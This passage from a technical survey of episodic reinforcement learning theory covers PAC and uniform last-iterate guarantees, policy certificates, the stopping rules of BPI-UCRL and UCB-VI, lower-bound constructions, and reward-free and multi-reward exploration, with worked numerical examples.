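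*Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) proves a bound of $d^2H^6/\varepsilon^2$ for deterministic transitions, assuming only that every policy's action values are linear in the features. If they are only approximately linear, the bound applies to shortfalls above a threshold that depends on the approximation error. Steier lists uniform-PAC guarantees for kernel methods and over-parameterised models as an open problem, at least under conditions that one can check from data.

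### When the bad episodes come late

A bound on the number of mistakes reduces the number of episodes needed for the random draw. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, at most M episodes have a shortfall above ε. If the learner draws from a run of 2M/δ episodes, the chance of picking a bad one is then at most δ/2, so the total probability of failure is at most δ. The number of episodes now contains one factor of 1/δ instead of the two from Markov's inequality. For the earlier example with S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, a mistake bound of $SAH^3\log(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ would reduce the run from 16 million to about 5.9 million episodes. At δ = 0.001, it would reduce the run from 40 billion to about 600 million.

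The learner still has to draw the policy it returns, because uniform-PAC, like PAC-MDP, does not limit when the mistakes occur. With C = 40,000 and H = 10, a learner could play optimally for a billion episodes, then lose the entire return of 10 in each of the next 400, and still satisfy the bound $C/\varepsilon^2$. Convergence to an optimal policy does not solve this, because it does not specify an episode after which the current policy is safe to install.

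Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, close this gap by bounding the shortfall in every episode by a function of the episode number. An algorithm has a uniform last-iterate (ULI) guarantee if

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\text{for all } k,\; \Delta_k \le F(\delta, k)\right) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where F is a power of 1/k times logarithmic factors. If $F = \sqrt{C/k}$, every policy from episode $C/\varepsilon^2$ onwards is ε-optimal. The learner can stop there and hand over its current policy, with no draw, no test and no extra factor of 1/δ.

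The guarantee implies uniform-PAC. A shortfall above ε can occur only while $\sqrt{C/k} > \varepsilon$, so at most $C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes have one. Summing $\sqrt{C/k}$ over K episodes gives regret of at most $2\sqrt{CK}$. F therefore cannot shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{k}$ on every problem, since the regret would then fall below known lower bounds. Because a ULI algorithm is uniform-PAC, the argument with the two bandits also applies to it, so its expected regret cannot stay low on every problem.

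### Why elimination works and optimism does not

Successive elimination, a standard bandit algorithm, already has a ULI guarantee. It plays the remaining actions in turn and permanently discards an action when its upper confidence bound falls below another's lower bound. Each action that remains after t rounds has had about t/A plays or more, enough to expose a large gap. Liu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the optimal action survives and every other action still in play has a gap of at most

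$$\sqrt{\frac{14A\log(4At^2/\delta)}{t}}.$$

For two actions and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.26 after ten thousand rounds and 0.03 after a million.

An optimistic algorithm never discards an action. If its bonus contains log t, it returns to bad actions infinitely often and has no ULI guarantee that converges to zero. The bandit algorithm lil'UCB uses an iterated logarithm, as UBEV does, and makes only finitely many mistakes, but some of them come too late. Suppose there are two actions with deterministic rewards and a gap of Δ. The algorithm plays the worse action whenever that action's bonus exceeds the better action's bonus by more than Δ. After enough plays, the worse action's bonus is only slightly above Δ. The algorithm then won't play it again until the better action's bonus is close to zero, which takes a very large number of rounds.

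Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall of lil'UCB can still be of order $t^{-1/4}$ in some late round $t$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, lil'UCB can play an action with a gap of 0.1 around round 10,000, while a $t^{-1/2}$ guarantee would exclude that action after round 100. Since lil'UCB is nearly optimal in the uniform-PAC sense, ULI is a strictly stronger requirement. Liu and colleagues add that optimistic algorithms typically have lower regret at first, and that when elimination overtakes them is an open question.

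For MDPs, their algorithm applies elimination to entire policies. It starts with a list of all deterministic policies and proceeds in phases:

1. It explores using only policies still on the list, choosing those that lead to the least-known states and actions. To do this, it replaces the reward with a measure of uncertainty.
2. It uses the estimated transition probabilities to compute the value of each remaining policy.
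3. It removes the policies that are clearly worse than the best one.

All policies share the same estimates of the transition probabilities, so the number of policies enters the bound only through its logarithm. The resulting guarantee is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S^3AH^5}{k}}\,\log\frac{kSAH}{\delta}.$$

Setting this equal to ε gives about $S^3AH^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is $S^2H^2$ times the lower bound, or 10,000 times with 10 states and 10 steps.

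Computation is a bigger obstacle than data. The algorithm has to evaluate every deterministic policy, and even this small example has about $10^{60}$ of them. Liu and colleagues leave an efficient version as an open problem and suggest eliminating actions instead of policies. Their method does not extend to linear MDPs, which can have infinitely many states and therefore infinitely many policies. For constrained problems, last-iterate guarantees rely on other methods and need many more episodes. The number is of order $\varepsilon^{-6}$ in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026).

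### Policy certificates

A learner whose latest policy is poor can still return a good earlier one if it can recognise it. Every low-regret run contains a policy whose shortfall is no larger than the average, but *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that the best iterate is not easy to compute from data.

Dann, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Certificates*, propose that before each episode $k$ the learner announce a certificate $c_k$, an upper bound on its shortfall $\Delta_k$. With probability at least 1 − δ, $c_k \ge \Delta_k$ must hold in all episodes at once. Always announcing H would meet that condition, so the definition also requires the certificates to become small. The cumulative version limits their sum over any number of episodes, and the mistake version limits how many can exceed ε, for every ε. Because each certificate is at least as large as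 the shortfall, the cumulative version implies a regret bound and the mistake version implies uniform-PAC.

Optimistic algorithms already compute half of what a certificate requires, namely an upper bound on the optimal value. The algorithm ORLC adds a lower bound on the value of the policy it is about to play:

$$\tilde Q_h = \hat r + \hat P\,\tilde V_{h+1} + \psi_h, \qquad \underline{Q}_h = \hat r + \hat P\,\underline{V}_{h+1} - \psi_h.$$

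Here $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ are the estimated rewards and transition probabilities, and $\psi_h$ is the confidence width for the given state and action. The policy maximises the upper bound $\tilde Q_h$, and both value functions use that policy's actions. The certificate is $c_k = \tilde V_1(s_1) - \underline{V}_1(s_1)$. It is valid because $\tilde V_1(s_1)$ is at least the optimal value and $\underline{V}_1(s_1)$ is at most the policy's own value.

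If the width on the machine is 0.01 everywhere, the upper and lower bounds move apart by at most 0.02 per step, so the certificate after three steps is at most 0.06. With a certificate of 0.06 and ε = 0.05, the learner would have to continue even if its policy were optimal, because it could not yet prove that the policy is within 0.05 of optimal.

The lower bound must account for the policy depending on the same data as the estimates. A standard solution is to bound the error of the whole vector of transition probabilities, but this widens the interval by a factor of about $\sqrt{S}$. Dann and colleagues avoid most of this widening by comparing the policy's value function with the optimal one, which does not depend on the data, and bounding the remaining difference recursively. They also use the distance between the upper and lower bounds to tighten the exploration bonus, so computing certificates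 makes learning more efficient.

### From certificates to identification

Certificates turn an online learner into an identification algorithm. The learner stores the policy with the smallest certificate so far and stops when that certificate is at most ε. Suppose the certificates in the first K episodes sum to at most $\sqrt{CK}$. The smallest cannot exceed the average, so

$$\min_{k \le K} c_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K c_k \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{C}{K}},$$

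and the learner stops after at most about $C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With the mistake version, if at most F certificates can ever exceed ε, one of the first F + 1 must be at most ε.

Like the random draw, this argument starts from an average, but it avoids the additional factors of 1/δ. The learner can identify the policy with the smallest certificate, and all certificates are valid together with probability 1 − δ, so selecting that policy adds no further risk. The selection also needs no test episodes, and the user can change ε during the run or stop at any time and take the best certified policy.

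Bad episodes can still occur late, but they no longer affect the output. If a learner with valid certificates returned to the always-run policy in every square-numbered episode, its certificate would have to be at least 0.576 each time. Steier recommends deploying a policy only when its certificate is at or below the tolerance, and collecting more data otherwise.

When transition probabilities are the same at every step, the number of ORLC's certificates above ε is at most of order

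$$\left(\frac{SAH^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon}\right)\log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

up to other logarithmic factors. The first term matches the lower bound for that setting. If transitions can change from step to step, one can treat each pair of state and step as a separate state. Replacing S with SH turns the two terms into $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ and $S^2AH^5/\varepsilon$.

The second term matters a lot unless ε is tiny. For S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 1, the first term is 40,000 and the second is 40 million. They are equal only at ε = 0.001. A run may end much earlier than this worst-case bound, because the learner stops as soon as one certificate is small enough.

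Identification also requires the problem to stay the same between episodes. Dann and colleagues consider a second setting, in which the rewards and transitions depend on background information that the learner sees before each episode, such as a patient's history. A small certificate for one patient then does not apply to the next. Certificates can still show when the learner's policy may be far from optimal. In a simulation with 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps, they changed the distribution of the background information after two million episodes. The true shortfalls and the certificates both rose sharply, with a correlation of 0.94.

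## Optimistic exploration with a stopping rule

A certificate bounds the shortfall of the policy the learner is about to play. But a learner that only has to deliver one policy at the end can explore with one policy and recommend another. BPI-UCRL, an algorithm by Kaufmann and colleagues, explores with the policy that has the highest upper confidence bound on its value and recommends the one with the highest lower confidence bound.

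### BPI-UCRL step by step

For each state, action and step, the learner keeps the number of visits n and the observed frequencies $\hat p$ of the next states. Its confidence region contains every distribution p with

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p, p) = \sum_{s'} \hat p(s') \log\frac{\hat p(s')}{p(s')} \le \frac{\beta(n,\delta)}{n}, \qquad \beta(n,\delta) = \log\frac{2SAH}{\delta} + (S-1)\log\left(e\left(1 + \frac{n}{S-1}\right)\right).$$

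The quantity on the left, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, all regions contain the true transition probabilities throughout the run.

Backward induction then runs twice, once with the most favourable distribution in each region C and once with the least favourable:

$$\overline Q_h = r_h + \max_{p \in C} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\overline V_{h+1}(s'), \qquad \underline Q_h = r_h + \min_{p \in C} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\underline V_{h+1}(s').$$

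In both cases the value of a state is the highest Q-value among its actions. Before each episode, the learner does the following:

1. It computes both sets of bounds from the data so far.
2. If $\overline V_1(s_1) - \underline V_1(s_1) \le \varepsilon$, it stops and outputs the policy that maximises the lower bounds $\underline Q_h$.
3. Otherwise, it plays one episode with the policy that maximises the upper bounds $\overline Q_h$.

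In the machine example, suppose the learner has seen 100 repairs, 80 of them successful, at each of the first two steps, and already knows everything else. With δ = 0.05, the confidence regions allow any success probability from 0.57 to 0.94, which puts the initial value between 1.48 and 1.94. The optimistic policy repairs a worn machine at step 2, since that could be worth 0.97. Under the lower bounds, running it is better, because running is certain to yield 0.80 and repairing is only guaranteed to yield 0.74. The learner stops if ε = 0.5, because the bounds guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.46 for the policy that repairs at step 1 and runs the machine from then on. It recommends that policy, whose true shortfall is 0.016.

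The proof of correctness is one line. If the learner stops while all regions contain the true probabilities, then

$$V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1) \;\ge\; \underline V_1(s_1) \;\ge\; \overline V_1(s_1) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; V_1^\star(s_1) - \varepsilon.$$

The first inequality holds because $\underline V_1(s_1)$ is the value of $\hat\pi$ under the least favourable probabilities. The second is the stopping rule, and the third holds because the upper bounds are optimistic. The learner never draws a policy at random, so the guarantee avoids the factor of 1/δ² in the conversion from regret.

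An older algorithm by Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour also maximises lower bounds, but it stops only when the bounds are close in every state. That can take a very long time if some states are hard to reach. BPI-UCRL needs a narrow interval only at the start state, and states that policies rarely reach add little to that interval's width.

### How long the learner explores

Until the learner stops, the gap between the bounds exceeds ε before every episode. Kaufmann and colleagues show that this gap is at most the total estimation error that the optimistic policy expects to meet:

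$$\varepsilon \;\le\; 4\sum_{h=1}^{H} (H-h) \sum_{s,a} p_h(s,a)\sqrt{\frac{\beta(n_h(s,a),\delta)}{n_h(s,a)}}.$$

Here $p_h(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy visits s and takes action a at step h, and the square root is capped at 1. The factor H − h appears because misplacing some probability can reduce the expected return by at most the reward still to come.

Now add up this inequality over T episodes. The n-th visit to a state-action pair at a given step contributes about $H\sqrt{\beta/n}$, and the sum of $1/\sqrt{n}$ over N visits is at most $2\sqrt{N}$. Each step receives T visits in total. The sum is largest when they spread evenly over the SA pairs, which gives at most about $\sqrt{SAT}$. With H steps and a factor of up to H at each,

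$$T\varepsilon \lesssim H^2\sqrt{SAT\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T \lesssim \frac{SAH^4}{\varepsilon^2}\,\beta.$$

For very small δ, β is roughly log(1/δ), and the rate is $SAH^4\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. For moderate δ, the part of β that grows with S is larger than the log(1/δ) part, and the rate is $S^2AH^4/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithms. With S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, Kaufmann and colleagues' theorem gives a bound of about 62 billion episodes, constants included. The term log(2SAH/δ) accounts for about 2% of that. As with ORLC, a run may stop much earlier than this worst-case bound.

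If transition probabilities are the same at every step, the learner can pool its data across steps, and H⁴ becomes H³.

### Bonuses that follow the variance

UCB-VI leaves the estimated probabilities as they are and adds a bonus. In *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Azar, Osband and Munos chose this bonus carefully enough to get the best possible leading term in the regret, up to logarithms. With transitions that vary by step, the algorithm computes

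$$\overline Q_h(s,a) = \min\left\{ r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat p_h(s' \mid s,a)\,\overline V_{h+1}(s') + b_h(s,a),\; H-h+1 \right\}.$$

A bonus based on Hoeffding's inequality is about $H\sqrt{\ell/n}$, where ℓ is a logarithmic term. It allows for next-state values that vary over the whole range from 0 to H, even if they are almost the same. Bernstein's inequality takes their variance into account and gives

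$$b_h(s,a) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat p}(\overline V_{h+1})\,\ell}{n}} + \frac{H^2\ell}{n}.$$

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) presents both versions and attributes a saving of $\sqrt H$ in regret to the second. The saving arises because, under any fixed policy, the expected variances of the next state's value over all steps sum to the variance of the episode's return. For the optimal policy on the machine, the first repair contributes 0.2007 and the second 0.0115. Their sum, 0.2122, is the variance of a return that is 2, 1 or 0.4 with probabilities 0.8, 0.16 and 0.04.

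An episode's return lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H². The Hoeffding bonus allows for a variance of order H² at every step, or H³ per episode. Summing the main part of the Bernstein bonus over K episodes gives

$$\sum_{k,h}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{n}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_{k,h}\mathrm{Var}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{k,h}\frac1n} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{H^2K}\,\sqrt{SAH\log K},$$

which is $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ up to logarithms. A complication is that the learner has to compute variances from its own optimistic values. As the proof in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025) shows, removing the $\sqrt H$ therefore takes a bound on how far these values exceed the optimal ones, in addition to a proof that they are optimistic.

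Ménard and colleagues turn UCB-VI into an identification algorithm, BPI-UCBVI. It explores with variance-based bonuses of this kind and computes a separate bound on the shortfall of the policy π that it will play next:

$$G_h(s,a) = \min\left\{H,\; 6\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat p}(\overline V_{h+1})\,\beta^\star}{n}} + \frac{36H^2\beta}{n} + \left(1+\frac3H\right)\sum_{s'}\hat p_h(s'\mid s,a)\,G_{h+1}(s',\pi_{h+1}(s'))\right\}.$$

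The learner stops when $G_1(s_1, \pi_1(s_1)) \le \varepsilon$ and outputs π itself, so $G_1$ serves as a certificate.

This rule saves a factor of H because its main term depends on the variance. It also removes the extra S for small ε, because $\beta^\star$ does not grow in proportion to S. The learner can use $\beta^\star$ in the main term because estimating the average of one fixed function, $V^\star$, does not require an accurate estimate of every transition probability. The remaining error depends on both the error in $\hat p$ and the distance between $\overline V$ and $V^\star$. Both shrink with more data, so β, which grows with S, appears only in a term that falls as 1/n. The factor 1 + 3/H accounts for the rest of the error and compounds to at most e³, about 20, over an episode.

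For ε ≤ 1/S², Ménard and colleagues prove that the learner stops after about $SAH^3\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to further logarithmic factors. With ten states, this condition means ε ≤ 0.01. The constant in their theorem exceeds 10¹⁵, so the bound shows how the number of episodes scales but is too loose to predict how long to train. The stopping rule also has large constants. For S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the 1/n term at the first step alone stays above ε for about 630,000 episodes, even on a deterministic problem.

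### A lower bound from one hidden action

Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, show that every algorithm needs at least on the order of $SAH^3\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes on some problem. They prove this using problems in which one slightly better choice is hidden among many identical ones.

Each episode starts in a waiting state, where the learner can stay until a deadline some fraction of the way through. When it leaves, it enters a tree in which each action leads to a different branch. At a leaf, every action leads to a good or a bad state with probability 1/2 each, except that one action at one leaf, taken at one particular step, reaches the good state with probability 1/2 + ε′. The learner then stays in the good or bad state until the episode ends. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step, but only after the deadline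 plus the time needed to cross the tree, so leaving the waiting state early gains nothing.

For example, an MDP might have 24 states, 4 actions and 30 steps, with a deadline at step 10. Three states are special and the other 21 form the tree, 16 of them as leaves. This gives 10 × 16 × 4 = 640 combinations of step, leaf and action. The good state gives reward for 17 steps, so ε′ = 0.05 raises the expected return by 17 × 0.05 = 0.85.

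Each factor in the bound comes from a part of this construction:

- The number of leaves grows in proportion to S, each leaf has A actions, and the learner can arrive at any of about H different steps. This makes about SAH combinations, and each episode tests only one of them.
- The good state pays for about H steps, so a difference of ε in return requires an ε′ of only about ε/H. Detecting such a small bias takes about $1/\varepsilon'^2$ tries, or H²/ε².
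- Ruling out a bias with error probability δ multiplies the number of tries by log(1/δ).

The proof compares each of these problems with a reference problem that has no better action. Let $E_i$ be the event that the recommended policy uses combination i in more than half of its episodes. If i is the better combination and ε′ is a suitable multiple of ε/H, any policy that uses i in at most half of its episodes has a shortfall above ε. For a PAC learner, $E_i$ must therefore have probability at least 1 − δ in that problem. In the reference problem, at most one $E_i$ can happen in any run, so their probabilities sum to at most 1.

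The data distinguish problem i from the reference problem only through tries of combination i. Let $N_i$ be the number of tries and let subscript 0 denote the reference problem. Each try contributes a divergence of about 2ε′², and a standard information inequality gives

$$2\varepsilon'^2\,\mathbb{E}_0[N_i] \;\gtrsim\; (1-\mathbb{P}_0(E_i))\log\frac1\delta - \log 2.$$

Adding this up over all m combinations, with one try per episode, leaves

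$$\mathbb{E}_0[\tau] \;\gtrsim\; \frac{(m-1)\log(1/\delta) - m\log 2}{2\varepsilon'^2}.$$

Substituting m ≈ SAH and ε′ ≈ ε/H gives the lower bound. The learner needs this many episodes on a problem where every policy is optimal, because with fewer it cannot rule out that some action is better.

When transitions are the same at every step, the time of arrival no longer matters, and the bound loses one factor of H. Dann and Brunskill's earlier lower bound had this smaller rate but covered only algorithms that output deterministic policies. Domingues and colleagues also allow randomised policies. They assume H is at least of order $\log_A S$, so that the learner has time to cross the tree.

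### Small sample sizes

Several algorithms match this lower bound once K is large. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, compare how many episodes each needs before its regret bound has the optimal order. They call this number the burn-in cost. The table gives some of their results, ignoring constants and logarithms, with values for the running example.

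| Algorithm | Burn-in cost | S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-VI | $S^3AH^3$ | 4 million |
| ORLC | $S^3AH^5$ | 400 million |
| UCB-Advantage | $S^6A^4H^{27}$ | 2.6 × 10³⁵ |
| UCBMQ | $SAH^5$ | 4 million |
| MVP, original version | $S^3AH$ | 40,000 |
| MVP, modified by Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 1 |

MVP (Monotonic Value Propagation) is another optimistic algorithm that estimates transition probabilities. A full table of these probabilities has about $S^2AH$ entries, and earlier analyses of such algorithms needed more than $S^2$ samples for their bounds to be useful. Zhang and colleagues found a new way to handle the dependence between the estimated probabilities and the values computed from them. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, their algorithm's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ times $(\log(SAHK/\delta))^{5/2}$ for any number of episodes $K$. This gives a PAC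 rate of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and $H$. Because this guarantee is converted from a regret bound, the user still receives a mixture of policies unless the learner draws and tests individual ones.

The logarithms increase the bound substantially. Regret is at most HK, so the theorem is useful only when its bound is below HK. In the running example, with δ = 0.05 and all constants set to 1, this takes about 14 billion episodes.

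### Removing the logarithms

Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, trace the extra logarithm in UCB-VI to its bonus. The usual bonus contains ℓ = log(K/δ), which is just as large after a million visits as after one. Summing the bonuses carries a factor of $\sqrt\ell$ into the regret. Their algorithm, MORE-UCBVI, uses a logarithm that shrinks with the number of visits. The main part of its bonus is approximately

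$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{n}\log\frac{B}{n\,\mathrm{Var}}}, \qquad B = \frac{HK}{SA},$$

where the logarithm never falls below 1. For a fixed variance q, the sum of these bonuses over N visits is at most about $\sqrt B + qN/\sqrt B$. Adding this up over all SAH combinations of state, action and step, with a total variance of at most about H²K, gives

$$SAH\sqrt B + \frac{H^2K}{\sqrt B} = 2\sqrt{SAH^3K}.$$

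No logarithm remains. Without the variance inside the logarithm, the first term would be larger by a factor of H in the worst case.

The smaller bonus no longer guarantees optimism, so the estimated values may fall below the optimal ones. Zamir and colleagues show that an underestimate at one step raises the underestimate at the step before by at most 1 + 1/(4H) times its expected size. Over a whole episode, this factor multiplies up to less than 2. They can then weight each possible underestimate by how often the optimal policy would meet it, which avoids having to guarantee every estimate at once. The expected regret is at most of order

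$$\sqrt{SAH^3K} + S^2AH^3(\log K)^2.$$

For identification, they apply the repeat-and-test method from earlier to about log₂(2/δ) runs, so the output is a single policy. With $L = \log(2/\delta)$, the total number of episodes is at most of order

$$\frac{SAH^3L}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H^2L^2}{\varepsilon^2} + S^3AH^3(\log(eSAH))^4L.$$

The second term pays for the tests and the third for burn-in. The first term dominates, and matches the lower bound up to a constant, if

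$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{S(\log(eSAH))^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta \ge e^{-SAH}.$$

In the running example, ε must be at most 0.002, while δ may be as small as $e^{-400}$. At ε = 1, again with all constants set to 1, the burn-in term is about 240,000 times the first term. Zamir and colleagues note that for larger ε, applying repeat-and-test to Zhang and colleagues' algorithm can give a better bound despite its logarithmic factors.

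This method fixes the number of episodes in advance. BPI-UCRL and BPI-UCBVI have weaker worst-case bounds, but they can stop as soon as they have collected enough data.

Part of the dependence on H comes from the scale of the rewards and the number of separate transition distributions. Horizon-free analyses remove both sources by limiting an episode's total reward to 1 and keeping the transitions the same at every step. In that setting, *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) gives regret of $\sqrt{SAK}$ up to logarithms, after a burn-in term of $S^8A^3$. With 10 states and 4 actions, that term is 6.4 billion. It is an open question whether the term can be reduced or removed.

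### Exploring before the reward is known

Designers often revise a reward function after seeing the policy it produces. BPI-UCRL would then have to explore again, because its data concentrate on states that matter for the original reward. In reward-free exploration, which Jin, Krishnamurthy and others introduced in 2020, the learner first explores without seeing any reward. It must then be able to plan an ε-optimal policy for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, this guarantee covers all such reward functions at once, including ones the user chooses after looking at the data.

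The output is an estimated model. It is accurate enough if, for every policy and reward, the value in the estimated model is within ε/2 of the true value. To see why, let $\pi^\star$ be optimal in the true MDP and $\hat\pi$ optimal in the estimated one, and let $\hat V$ denote values in the estimated model. Then

$$V^{\pi^\star} - V^{\hat\pi} = \left(V^{\pi^\star} - \hat V^{\pi^\star}\right) + \left(\hat V^{\pi^\star} - \hat V^{\hat\pi}\right) + \left(\hat V^{\hat\pi} - V^{\hat\pi}\right).$$

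The middle term is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ is optimal in the estimated model. The other two are at most ε/2 each.

Kaufmann and colleagues' reward-free algorithm, RF-UCRL, bounds these errors with a function that involves neither a reward nor a particular policy:

$$E_h(s,a) = \min\left\{H-h,\; (H-h)\sqrt{\frac{2\beta(n_h(s,a),\delta)}{n_h(s,a)}} + \sum_{s'}\hat p_h(s'\mid s,a)\max_b E_{h+1}(s',b)\right\}.$$

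The square root bounds the error in the estimated transition probabilities, and H − h is the largest total reward possible after step h under any reward function. Taking the maximum over actions makes the bound hold for every policy. RF-UCRL plays the policy that maximises E, which leads it to the states and actions where its estimates are least certain. It stops when $E_1(s_1,a) \le \varepsilon/2$ for all actions a. The algorithm is close to the one Fiechter proposed in 1994 for a single reward function. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that Fiechter's confidence argument lacked some union bounds, which they add.

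In simulations, the learner started in the middle of a chain of 31 states whose only reward was at the right end. RF-UCRL explored the whole chain, while BPI-UCRL concentrated on the half with the reward and stopped much sooner. On some easy problems, however, an optimistic learner identifies a near-optimal policy more slowly because it favors promising states.

RF-UCRL needs about

$$\frac{SAH^4}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta + S\right)$$

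episodes. BPI-UCRL has the same bound, but better algorithms can remove the additional S when there is only one reward. In reward-free exploration it is unavoidable, since Jin, Krishnamurthy and others proved a lower bound of order $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$.

A single transition shows where this factor comes from. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states with equal probability and the learner has tried it 10,000 times. If half of the states, chosen before seeing the data, are worth 1 and the rest 0, the estimated average value is typically off by about 0.005. If the values are instead chosen after seeing the data, with 1 for exactly the states that came up more often than expected and 0 for the rest, the estimate is too high by about 0.04. With S states and n tries, this second error scales as $\sqrt{S/n}$, so keeping it small takes a number of samples proportional to S for each state,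 action and step.

Ménard and colleagues reduce H⁴ to H³ with the RF-Express algorithm. The learner cannot compute the variance of values without a reward, which seems to rule out variance-based bonuses. RF-Express instead uses a bonus proportional to $H^2\beta/n$ and takes a square root only after adding up the bonuses over an episode. The proof relies on the variance of the return being at most H² for every reward function. Since 1/n falls faster than the usual $1/\sqrt n$, the learner moves on sooner to less familiar actions.

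A model that is accurate for all rewards can also evaluate the same policy on several objectives. A learner can therefore use it to maximise reward subject to limits on costs, as later sections describe.

### Learning policies for a finite list of rewards

Many users have a few candidate objectives and do not need a model that works for all of them. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that knows M reward functions in advance and must output an ε-optimal policy for each. Separate runs would multiply the number of episodes by M. Their algorithm needs only

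$$\frac{SAH^3\log M}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes up to other logarithms, for every ε and with no burn-in term. For 1,000 rewards, the factor is about 7 instead of 1,000.

The algorithm works in phases and shares its transition data among all rewards:

1. In each episode, it draws one reward at random from a weighted list and plays an optimistic policy for it, using a version of MVP. It also records the optimistic policies for all other rewards without playing them.
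2. It then replays each policy that it played eight times to collect fresh data, and uses these data to compute a conservative value estimate for every recorded policy.
3. For each reward, it compares the optimistic and conservative estimates. Rewards with a larger gap get more weight in the next phase.

About $(H/\varepsilon)\log M$ phases are enough for the adjusted weights to bring the error below ε for all rewards at once. Each phase takes about $SAH^2/\varepsilon$ episodes, so the total is about $(SAH^3/\varepsilon^2)\log M$ episodes.

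The lower bound contains the smaller of $\log M$ and $S$, where $M$ is the number of rewards. Once $M$ exceeds about $e^S$ (about 22,000 rewards with ten states), the reward-free exploration rate of $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ applies. A related setting fixes the list of rewards in advance but hides it from the learner during exploration. According to Chen and Zhang, the best rate for that setting is due to Ridel and Cohen and has the same leading term, plus a burn-in term of $S^2AH^4\log M/\varepsilon$.

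For each reward, Chen and Zhang's algorithm outputs a uniform mixture of the policies it recorded. A user who wants a single policy for each reward would have to draw and test candidates as before. Testing them separately for every reward takes about $MH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, so the number of episodes is again proportional to M, though without the factor SAH.

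## When low regret slows identification

An optimistic learner favours policies that look good, so it may rarely visit the states it most needs to learn about. In the machine example, running at step 1 instead of repairing lowers the expected return by 0.496 but yields five times as much data on whether to repair a worn machine at step 2.

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that low regret can slow identification by an arbitrarily large amount. On some problems, every low-regret algorithm needs far more episodes to identify a good policy than an algorithm that explores without regard to reward.

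### An informative action that pays badly

Their first example has two steps. In the start state, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and leads to $s_1$ with probability $1 - p$ and to $s_2$ with probability $p$. A second action, the detour, gives no reward and always leads to $s_2$. In each of $s_1$ and $s_2$, one action gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2$, and a better one does so with probability $1/2 + g_i$, where $g_i$ is the action gap in $s_i$.

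Suppose a learner runs an algorithm whose expected regret after K episodes is at most $C_1K^\alpha + C_2$, with α < 1, and then uses the data in any way it likes to choose a policy. To output the optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs a number of episodes of order at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{g_1^2} + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{p\,g_2^2}.$$

A learner that takes the detour whenever it wants data from $s_2$ avoids the factor 1/p in the second term.

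The proof counts visits to $s_2$, where finding the better action takes about $\log(1/\delta)/g_2^2$ visits. The safe action provides at most $pK$ of these on average, and the detour provides the rest. Each detour loses about 1 in expected return, so the regret bound allows at most about $C_1K^\alpha + C_2$ detours. If this is far fewer than the number of visits required, most visits must come from the safe action, which takes $1/p$ episodes per visit on average.

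With p = 0.01, gaps of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each of the two states must be visited about 30,000 times, ignoring constants. Deliberate exploration achieves this in about 60,000 episodes. A learner with regret of $\sqrt{48K}$, the UCB-VI rate for a problem of this size, needs about 2 million episodes. About 20,000 of its visits to $s_2$ come from the safe action and about 10,000 from detours. If regret grows only as log K, the learner takes hardly any detours and needs nearly 3 million episodes.

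The theorem requires $\log(1/\delta)/g_2^2$ to be large compared with the regret bound. With gaps of 0.1, about 300 visits to the neglected state are enough, and regret of $\sqrt{48K}$ allows that many within about 1,700 episodes. Such a regret bound therefore slows identification only if identification requires a lot of data from the neglected state.

The choice of ε also matters. With gaps of 0.01, a wrong action in $s_2$ lowers the expected return by only 0.0001, so a user who sets ε = 0.01 can ignore that state. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore give a second example, with S second-step states, in which the goal is an ε-optimal policy. The best first action gives a reward of 1 and leads to the i-th second-step state with probability about $2^{-i}$. Each of S other first actions gives no reward and always leads to one particular second-step state. In every second-step state, the best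 action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the others do so with probability 0.1.

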